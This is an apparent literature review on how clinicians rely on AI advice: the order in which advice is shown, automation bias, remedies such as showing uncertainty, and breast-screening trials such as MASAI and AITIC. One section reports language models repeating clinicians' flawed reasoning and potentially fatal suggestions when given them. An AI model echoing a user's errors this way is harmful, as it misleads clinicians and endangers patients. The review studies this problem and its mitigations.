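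How often people follow a model overall is much less informative than which of its answers they follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They are always right if they override only its mistakes, but right only a third of the time if they override only its correct answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following a model too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. A warning to trust the model less might reduce the first loss but doesn't reduce the second.

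The best rate of switching to the model's answer also varies from person to person. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, the model was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents but only 55% of those with consultants. A junior who always switched would correct two errors for each one introduced, while a consultant would correct only 1.2. Yet the juniors' agreement with the model barely rose when they could see its output, from 0.54 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

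### Experiments on the order of advice

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of the two orders at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's output with the image, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers, which they could then revise.

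| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the model's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported when the model flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the model was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |

*For the findings on which experts usually agree.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the model's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, so the order changed how much they relied on the model without clearly improving their ability to judge its advice. Anchoring was clearest for findings scored near the model's 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the advice first reported 20% of the findings scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, where a red triangle appeared. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The evidence in the images can hardly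 have changed so much between a score of 59% and one of 60%, so most of the jump among radiologists who saw the advice first probably came from the triangle.

The human-first radiologists seem to have been anchored too, but to their own answers. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the model's. If the reader in the running example switched in 5% of disagreements regardless of who was right, sensitivity would rise only from 85% to 85.25%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording an answer first did not take longer.

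With 19 participants, the study could not detect small differences in accuracy. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%. The two groups had nearly the same sensitivity, at 84% and 83%.

A later experiment in Management Science, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, more clearly favoured human-first. Physicians received advice after making an initial diagnosis, alongside the clinical information, or not at all. Their accuracy was highest when the advice came after the diagnosis and lowest without advice. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct from incorrect advice, which means a wider gap between a and b in the formula. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them.

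The physicians in this experiment thought aloud as they worked, which let the researchers follow their reasoning. Explaining their diagnoses may itself have made them consider the advice more carefully than the veterinary radiologists did. A hospital that only adds a box for a provisional answer might not get the same benefit.

In the largest of the three experiments, neither order was clearly better overall. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) recruited 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The clinicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's and criticise both. Twenty-seven clinicians saw the model's analysis first, and 43 first worked with ordinary resources such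 as medical databases. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

Clinicians scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with ordinary resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller but useful one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient's care most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

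The 75% comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the model's analysis, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's average with its help.

The two groups differed in more than order. The comparison of the two analyses appeared automatically for the AI-second group, but clinicians in the AI-first group had to request it. The model received only the case in the AI-first group. In the AI-second group it also received the clinician's answers, which affected its analysis.

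### When the clinician's answer influences the model

Everett and colleagues instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's, and later checked whether it had done so in a random sample of 29 cases from each group. The model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and all three of a comparable clinician's diagnoses in 3% when it had not. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small and covers only two of the six written cases, but the difference for diagnoses, 14 cases against one, is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

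A clinician in the AI-second group might have taken this agreement as confirmation. In the running example, suppose the model changes its answer to match the reader's in half of their disagreements. Agreement on the 100 cancers rises from 78% to 89%, but the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 87.5%. The model now correctly flags only 6.75 of the cancers the reader missed, down from 13.5. With the same switching rates of 60% and 20%, the reader's final sensitivity falls from 91.4% to 88.2%.

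In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. They ran each model on the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. The expert's reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to list the correct diagnosis, partly because the expert's own list included it and the models could copy it. The flawed reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely to list it.

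The drop in accuracy varied widely around the average. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but between 1.7 and 4.4 points for GPT-5 when it used more computation to reason before answering. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy hardly changed. Later models may therefore be less easily misled, but a hospital should test the model and settings it uses.

When three of the models were told that the clinician was uncertain, they regained the accuracy they had lost to flawed reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. Another safeguard was to run a model 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of clinician suggestions the models repeated, among those experts had judged potentially fatal, from 32.1% to 5.3%.

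A simpler precaution is to keep the second opinion blind. The software can analyse the case in a separate session and store its answer before anyone enters the clinician's. The case notes need blinding too, because a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis can influence the software in the same way as the clinician's answer. Blinding keeps the software from copying the clinician's errors, but both can still make the same error if they rely on the same misleading evidence.

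### How much damage wrong advice does

Good models give wrong advice too rarely for a small study to measure its effect, so experimenters often insert errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

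Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted it. Since the flawed set contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. But every physician had access to advice, so the trial can't show how much of the loss came from wrong advice making physicians do worse than they would have alone, and how much came from lacking correct advice.

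*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026), includes a group without advice. In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted reasoning puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that gave either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the chatbot got about 46% right, compared with 71% when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

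A chatbot can still help people who follow it this readily. Accuracy rises by 25 points with correct advice and falls by 15 with wrong advice, so average accuracy improves if the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40). This calculation assumes people would behave the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, and it counts all mistakes equally.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A deployed system would probably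 not make so many errors right after a perfect start, so these figures show how much wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Remedies for misplaced reliance

Asking people to commit to an answer first is the best-tested remedy. It changed how people used advice in all the experiments above, but the results conflict on whether it helps them tell good advice from bad.

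Another remedy is to show how certain the model is. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists who checked photographs of filled prescriptions against reference images. Each made 100 checks alone and 100 with a model's help. Half the pharmacists saw only whether features such as colour and shape matched, while the rest also saw a chart of the model's predicted probabilities.

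| Correct decisions | No help | Help without uncertainty | Help with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, model advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right drug, model advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, model advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, model advises accepting it | – | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

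Showing uncertainty helped pharmacists resist wrong advice, but it also led them to reject more correctly filled prescriptions that the model had recognised as correct. Overall accuracy was slightly lower than without the chart. Lester and colleagues emphasise the protection against approving a wrong drug, the most dangerous error. However, each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 versus 23 correct decisions out of 30, which is very weak evidence.

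The team also lowered the model's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. In a pharmacy using the original model, nearly all the advice would be correct, and the unnecessary rejections would matter more. There is little other evidence on showing certainty. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found two studies. In one, showing certainty improved clinicians' performance, except when the system indicated high certainty, in which case performance fell.

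A designer can also change the kind of advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared a model that recommends an answer with one that acts as a devil's advocate and one that offers analysis without a recommendation. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. The analysis reduced both errors, but only when the model performed poorly. Paying people for correct answers has had a modest effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment with a model chosen because it was usually wrong. People's accuracy was 27% without the model and 9% with it. Payment raised accuracy with the model to only 16%.

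Hiding the advice from the first decision-maker prevents it from influencing that person. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared this with showing the advice before or after the human judgement in four medical studies. In its version, one person judges the case without seeing the model's output. If that person and the model disagree, a second person judges the case without direct contact with the first, and the majority decides. This arrangement was the most accurate for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while showing the advice first was the most accurate for electrocardiograms (82%).

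This arrangement is close to the full arbitration described earlier, and it benefits from a second human judgement on disputed cases. When the model advises a single person, there is no second judgement, so comparing the two arrangements doesn't isolate the benefit of hiding the advice. A service would have to consider whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra work.

### Whether reliance grows with use

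Most experiments last a single session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that such experiments can't show whether an effect persists. It adds that the few longer studies mostly measure trust and reliance, not whether people can still judge cases alone. In one of those studies, logistics professionals came to trust a model more even though they recognised its imperfections. In another, chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used a model's feedback.

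Using a model more can make people more discerning about when to rely on it. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) described learning where a tool tends to fail and checking those areas more carefully. Von Felten and colleagues found some experimental support for this. Their 46 participants, who were not medical experts, diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants' reliance became better calibrated over repeated cases when the model's training data contained a balanced mix of the diseases, but not when an excess of dengue cases made the model favour that diagnosis.

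First impressions may matter as much as the amount of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. Users may therefore trust a model too much if it happens to be right in its first few cases.

People can also grow more comfortable with a model without any evidence that they use it better. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* describes two surveys, six months apart, in a radiology department that had adopted a model for finding blood clots in the lungs. The share of respondents who felt more secure in their reports with the model rose from 46% to 78%, although the share who wanted to keep it fell from 62% to 56%. Neither figure measures whether radiologists accepted more wrong answers. A department would have to measure a and b repeatedly over months of use to find that out.

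### The case for showing the advice first

The argument for AI-first is strongest when the model is clearly the better judge. Suppose the reader's sensitivity is 75%, the model's is 95% and their errors are independent. Of every 100 cancers, on average, only the model detects 23.75 and only the reader detects 3.75. A reader who switches in 60% of disagreements when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong reaches a sensitivity of only 88.5%. This reader is as discerning as before, but would reach 95% by always following the model. Even a reader who never accepted wrong advice would have to accept at least 84% of the correct advice in disagreements to match the model.

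Under these conditions, anchoring on the model's answer pulls people towards the better judgement, while asking people to answer first gives them a worse answer to defend. This could explain why the AI-first clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues made better decisions about diagnosis and next steps. The trial used a version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25, and models have improved considerably since.

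If the model is much better than the person, even showing its advice first may waste some of its advantage. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* concludes that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh predictions correctly, it is usually best to assign each case either to a person or to the model, and rarely to a person with the model's help. That would replace the advisory design with one of the two-threshold designs described earlier.

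An organisation may have other reasons to want a person to decide, such as legal responsibility or patients' preferences. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), participants judging imagined consultations said, without being asked, that they preferred the physician to form a view before receiving AI support.

AI-first leaves no record of unaided judgements, so an organisation that wants to know whether the model is still more accurate than people could hide the advice on a random tenth of cases. With 10,000 cases and a prevalence of 30%, that tenth would include about 300 positive cases, enough to measure a person's unaided sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. In breast screening, a tenth of 10,000 mammograms would include only about 10 cancers, too few to tell a reader with 85% sensitivity from one with 75%.

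## Evidence from breast-cancer screening

Researchers have tried similar models in many positions in breast screening and have usually compared them with the same standard, double reading. This makes it easier than in other fields to see how position affects the results. One commercial model, Transpara, has been used to filter exams, act as a second reader, mark images, and decide whether one or two humans read an exam. The samples are also large, and cancer registries eventually record many of the cancers that screening missed.

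The recall rate under ordinary double reading varies between countries. In the studies below, it was about 2% in the Swedish trial MASAI but 4% to 5% in Aberdeen and in Córdoba, Spain. A 10% relative rise in recalls therefore affects a share of screened women more than twice as large in Aberdeen or Córdoba as in MASAI.

### Pooled results by position

Sossavi and colleagues pooled one arrangement from each of the 13 studies in their review, which together cover 1.03 million examinations. On average across all positions, using a model changed neither the number of cancers found (ratio 1.01) nor the number of recalls (1.00). The effect on recalls differed greatly between studies, so the review also groups the studies by the model's position.

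| Position of the model | Studies | Cancers found, relative to usual reading (95% interval) | Recalls, relative to usual reading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Independent second reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Marks shown during reading | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

"Triage" here covers filters, designs with two thresholds, and MASAI, in which the model only decided how many people read each mammogram. Together, these studies found as many cancers as usual with 11% fewer recalls, but recalls fell only in the four simulated studies, by 8% to 22%. In the interim results of MASAI, the only live trial in the group, recalls rose slightly, from 2.04% to 2.15% of women, while the number of cancers found rose by 20%.

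Much of this contrast comes from the method. A simulated filter deletes low-scoring mammograms from an old record, so it can remove recalls that readers made but can't add any. The detection rate held steady partly because the studies chose thresholds meant to preserve it. One study set its threshold at the lowest score of any cancer that radiologists had caught in a separate sample. But live use can also lower recalls. De Vries and colleagues cite a Danish region where routine use of AI came with 20.5% fewer recalls and about one more cancer found per 1,000 women.

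When a model replaces the second reader, the effect on recalls depends on how disagreements with the first reader are resolved. One German simulation used the OR rule without arbitration, so a recall from either was enough. The process found the same 115 cancers as double reading, but recalls rose from 2,390 to 4,551. The model's threshold also matters. In a Danish simulation of one model at two settings, the more sensitive setting increased arbitrations by 78% and recalls by a quarter. The stricter setting increased arbitrations by 38% and left recalls unchanged, but found fewer cancers (5.1 per 1,000 compared with 5.5).

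How much the extra arbitrations matter depends on how much reader time each one takes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated Google's model as second reader on 115,973 British mammograms. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reader time fell by only 32%, because the study counts one arbitration as five readings. At that rate, the 15 extra arbitrations per 100 women in the Australian simulation described earlier would take as much time as 75 of the 100 readings saved.

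Replacing one of two radiologists with a model need not cause a surge in arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, a live Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist and a model found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The radiologist and model also sent 21% fewer cases to a consensus discussion and recalled slightly fewer women. Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a reader may simply move the work to arbitration, but they base this on simulations.

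There is little evidence on showing marks during reading. Both studies compared results before and after a clinic adopted the software, so any other change between the two periods could have affected the results. The Córdoba study found 108 cancers with the marks and 70 without, among 11,998 women in each period. The American study found 43 among 5,883 examinations with the marks and 41 among 7,002 without. The pooled interval runs from 10% fewer cancers with the marks to 91% more.

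A larger study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed routine use at 12 German sites but was also not randomised. Sossavi and colleagues report that detection was 17.6% higher with the software, recalls did not change, and the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds.

### What simulations leave out

Sossavi and colleagues describe 11 of their 13 studies as retrospective simulations, but their own table lists two of those 11, the studies of marks, as comparisons of live use, so nine is a better count. Simulations are still most of the evidence, and they leave gaps that a larger simulation wouldn't fill.

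A simulation cannot confirm a cancer that nobody investigated at the time. If the model flags a woman whom both readers passed, the old record shows a cancer only if a doctor diagnosed one later. Oberije and colleagues found that their model flagged 41.2% of the interval cancers in their data, but they treat this as an indication of what a live safety net might find. A reviewer might have looked at the flagged area and dismissed it. The model may also have flagged the wrong place. The model in the study by Kelly and colleagues flagged 25% of later interval cancers, but it marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those.

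The old record also lacks the human decisions that a new arrangement would require. When the model's simulated result differs from the first reader's decision, the case needs an arbiter, but nobody arbitrated it if the two original readers agreed. Several of the studies used the second reader's old opinion in place of arbitration, although that reader did not know the case was in dispute and had not seen the model's marks. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work showing that this shortcut understates the effect on both cancer detection and recalls.

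A threshold chosen on old images can also be wrong for new ones. After their simulation, Kelly and colleagues ran the model silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. On the older images, the model had recommended recalling 6.5% of women. At the two London services, it recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3%, so the team had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. The model still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so checking only the AUC would not have revealed the problem.

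### GEMINI: one model in 17 arrangements

GEMINI, the Aberdeen evaluation, avoids some of these gaps because its safety net was live. The other 16 arrangements were wholly or partly simulated: a stricter safety net, five forms of triage and ten combinations of triage with a safety net. All used the same model and the same 10,889 women, so differences between them come from where the model was placed and the threshold it used.

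The safety net found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by double reading. Seven were invasive and four were confined to the milk ducts, and three of those four were high-grade. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so in their cases the model's marks led reviewers to reverse a human decision that was more considered than a quick first reading. Because 11 is a small number, the true gain could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.8 cancers per 1,000 women, allowing for chance alone.

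ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, also found a gain from adding the model as a third reader instead of replacing one of the two radiologists. Detection rose from 4.50 to 4.84 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 8%, compared with 10% in Aberdeen. Consensus discussions rose by 38%.

In 54% of the flagged cases they dismissed, the Aberdeen reviewers cited no notable change since an earlier mammogram. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a model that can compare images over time would waste less of the reviewers' effort. The evidence for this is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which giving a model the earlier images did not significantly change its AUC. But that study used three-dimensional mammograms, and an AUC over all examinations could hide an improvement on the false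 alarms that reviewers see.

The arrangement that the Aberdeen team had chosen in advance as its main one puts the model in two positions:

1. One person reads every mammogram. If that reader and the model both decide against recall, there is no second human reading.
2. All other cases go through ordinary double reading, with arbitration if necessary.
3. If the outcome is still no recall but the model's score is above a second, stricter threshold, senior readers look again.

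The first step saves work and avoids some false alarms, which offsets the work and recalls that the last step adds. Using both steps would have found all 117 cancers with 0.8% fewer recalls than double reading. Human readings would have fallen by 31% with one final reviewer, 25% with two and 19% with three. The live safety net used two or three reviewers, so the 25% and 19% figures are closer to Aberdeen's practice. Three other combinations improved every measure the team tested, cutting recalls by 2.9% to 5.6%, but each would have found one or two fewer cancers than the main arrangement.

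These figures exclude many of the women who attended. The model could not read 1,260 examinations, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use. If those women had ordinary double reading, the saving over the whole group would fall from 31% to about 28%, and the gain from 1.0 to 0.9 cancers per 1,000. A coding error also kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the model. When the model is used as a safety net, such a failure returns the service to its usual accuracy, but when it has replaced a second reader, the service needs spare staff to do the missing readings.

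### Interval cancers and the MASAI trial

A model can increase the number of cancers found at screening without reducing the number missed. The additional cancers may include some that would have caused symptoms before the next screen, some that the next screen would have found in time, and some that would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, helps to distinguish these cases because it falls only when screening catches more of the first kind.

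Leaving out interval cancers and those found at the next screen can make any reader look far better. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the model's sensitivity was 91% when only cancers found at the original screen counted. When the later cancers were included, it was 54%, and the first human reader's was 44%. Many tumours were probably too small to see, or not yet there, up to three years before diagnosis. These low figures therefore don't mean that readers overlooked half of all visible cancers. Some interval cancers will occur however good the reading is, so the useful comparison is between two similar groups of women.

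MASAI made that comparison by randomising 105,934 Swedish women. The model gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the model's marks. The model could therefore remove the second reading but could not clear a woman without a radiologist reading her mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement reduced the reading workload by 44%.

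Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, with two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
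| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly did so, but it did not show that the rate fell. Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and the AI group did have 11 fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall of that size.

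The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of fewer missed cancers than it appears. Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, there would have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, not 11 fewer. Most were probably cancers that a later screen would have found, and some would never have caused symptoms. Finding more cancers raises the calculated sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 338 cancers found and 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Earlier diagnosis may still benefit these women, but a two-year count of interval cancers can't measure that benefit.

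MASAI is nevertheless the strongest evidence in this field for any placement of a model. It compared randomised groups, radiologists worked with the model's output in real time, and the follow-up covered women whom screening had cleared. However, the model both allocated readers and marked suspicious areas, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

### AITIC: mammograms that nobody reads

A double-reading programme that keeps one human reader for every mammogram can save at most half its readings. To save more, it must leave some mammograms without a human reader. AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, tested this. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reports that, under the AI strategy, no radiologist assessed examinations scoring below 8, and two radiologists read the rest with the model's support.

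*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with ordinary double reading. Detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. The trial could not show that this increase stayed within its preset limit, although Allegretto reported that it had.

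The extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis about as often as ordinary ones. The rates imply roughly 220 more recalls and 31 more cancers, or one cancer for every seven extra recalls, compared with one for every seven or eight recalls under double reading. Detection and recalls rose only with standard two-dimensional mammograms, by 1.6 per 1,000 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. Both remained stable with tomosynthesis, which takes three-dimensional images.

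A filter cannot find a cancer that double reading would miss, so the gain must have come from the other part of the strategy, in which two radiologists read the highest-scoring third of mammograms with the model's help. A programme might therefore gain as much or more by giving radiologists that help and still having someone read the low-scoring mammograms. AITIC supports the narrower claim that the cancers gained through the model's advice outnumbered those lost through the filter.

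The trial could measure both because it was paired, meaning that the team applied the two reading strategies to every examination instead of dividing the women into two groups. If the filter cleared a cancer that standard reading caught, it counted as a miss for the AI strategy, but the woman still had her diagnosis. Pairing also makes a small difference easier to detect, because both strategies are tested on the same cancers. The difference between 228 and 197 cancers had a p-value below 0.001 in the paired trial, but it would not have been statistically significant between two separate groups of 31,301 women.

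The comparison leaves out cancers that both strategies missed. The filter cleared roughly 20,000 women, and registry follow-up would show how many of them developed an interval cancer. Suppose 20 did. The filter's false omission rate would then include those 20 as well as the cancers it cleared but radiologists caught. Both strategies would have missed the 20, so counting them would lower both sensitivities without changing which was higher. Radiologists could also re-examine the 20 women's original images to see whether any signs of cancer had been visible.

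Unlike in MASAI, follow-up could not measure a separate interval-cancer rate for each strategy, because every woman benefited from both. In routine use, the cancers that only standard reading caught would become interval cancers or go undetected until the next screen. Measuring that effect directly would require randomising some women to have no human reading when their score is low. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew nobody else would look at the cleared cases.

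Removing the human reader also removes a check on image quality, which detection figures don't measure. Esperanza Elías-Cabot, who led the trial, and her colleagues say such a programme would also need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the model, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. A radiologist who opens a badly positioned mammogram can ask for another, but a filter might give it a low score, and the woman would go home without a repeat image.

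### New trials and current rules

The British trial EDITH, which compares double reading with using a model as second reader and using a model for triage, has begun recruiting. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial has a budget of £10 million and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Its ISRCTN entry lists two standards for success: at least one more cancer found per 1,000 women, and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The live studies in the table can be compared with the same standards. Figures for usual reading are in brackets.

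| Live study and position | Fewest people reading a mammogram | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD: model as second reader | 1 | 4.7 (4.5) | 28.0 (29.3) | −50%, before arbitration |
| GEMINI: safety net | 2 | 10.7 (9.7) | 50 (45) | +6% |
| MASAI, interim results: one reader or two | 1 | 6.1 (5.1) | 21.5 (20.4) | −44% |
| AITIC: filter, then two readers with the model's support | 0 | 7.3 (6.3) | 55 (48) | −64% |

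Only MASAI's figures meet both standards. The safety net and AITIC found enough extra cancers but recalled too many women, while the second reader in ScreenTrustCAD kept recalls down but found too few extra cancers. GEMINI's main combination would also meet both standards, though its triage part was simulated. If the model cannot read a woman's images, EDITH will still count her in the group to which she was assigned, so its results will include the dilution that GEMINI's leave out.

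EDITH's first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, and even its final analysis may not show whether their rate falls. The British data that Kelly and colleagues used had 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years. At that rate, a trial would need about 350,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall, but the plan for EDITH is about 220,000.

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two Norwegian trials that may help separate the effects that MASAI combined. In both, the model's result determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The first reader sees that result in AIMS 2, planned for about 40,000 women, but not in AIMS 1, planned for about 140,000. The comparison will be imperfect because medium-risk examinations get two readers in AIMS 1 but only one in AIMS 2. In these trials and in EDITH,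 a model cannot clear a mammogram that nobody has read.

Another recent trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested MRI as the follow-up to a safety net's flag. Its model selected women at high risk of cancer despite a negative mammogram, and some of them had an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. An MRI can reveal a tumour that is invisible on a mammogram, which avoids much of the problem of dependent errors. Because the trial compared selected women with and without MRI, it shows the value of scanning them but not whether the model selects better than a simpler rule, such as one based on breast density.

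The rules on where a programme may place a model are stricter than the trial results would suggest. The Norwegian institute notes that Transpara has a CE mark, which means it meets European safety requirements for medical devices, but a screening programme can still insist on human readers. Kelly and colleagues note that Britain's NHS programme requires two human readers, so using a model as the second reader outside a trial would mean changing national guidelines. The American device rules mentioned earlier are likewise based on the assumption that a clinician reviews every image.

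The European Commission's advisory *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour double reading with AI support over double reading without it. In July 2026, more than five months after MASAI's final results, they still suggested that programmes not replace double reading with a single AI-supported reader. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for each as very low. Many Swedish regions have nonetheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

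## Evidence from emergency triage, warning alerts and symptom assessment

In breast screening, a model works from the same mammogram whether it is used first or last, but in emergency care, more information becomes available as the patient moves through the process. A triage nurse may have only a short conversation and a set of vital signs, while a doctor two hours later has blood results and a scan. Delay is also more dangerous in emergency care, because a patient who is struggling to breathe may not survive a wait of a day or two. But some early mistakes are easier to correct, because a patient whom the nurse wrongly puts in the slow queue is still in the building, where staff may notice that they are getting worse.

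Under-triage is assigning a patient a less urgent level of care than they need, and over-triage is assigning a more urgent one. The under-triage rate among emergencies is 100% minus the sensitivity to emergencies. Over-triage does the patient less harm, but each person wrongly moved to the front of the queue makes others wait longer.

### Urgency suggestions for emergency nurses

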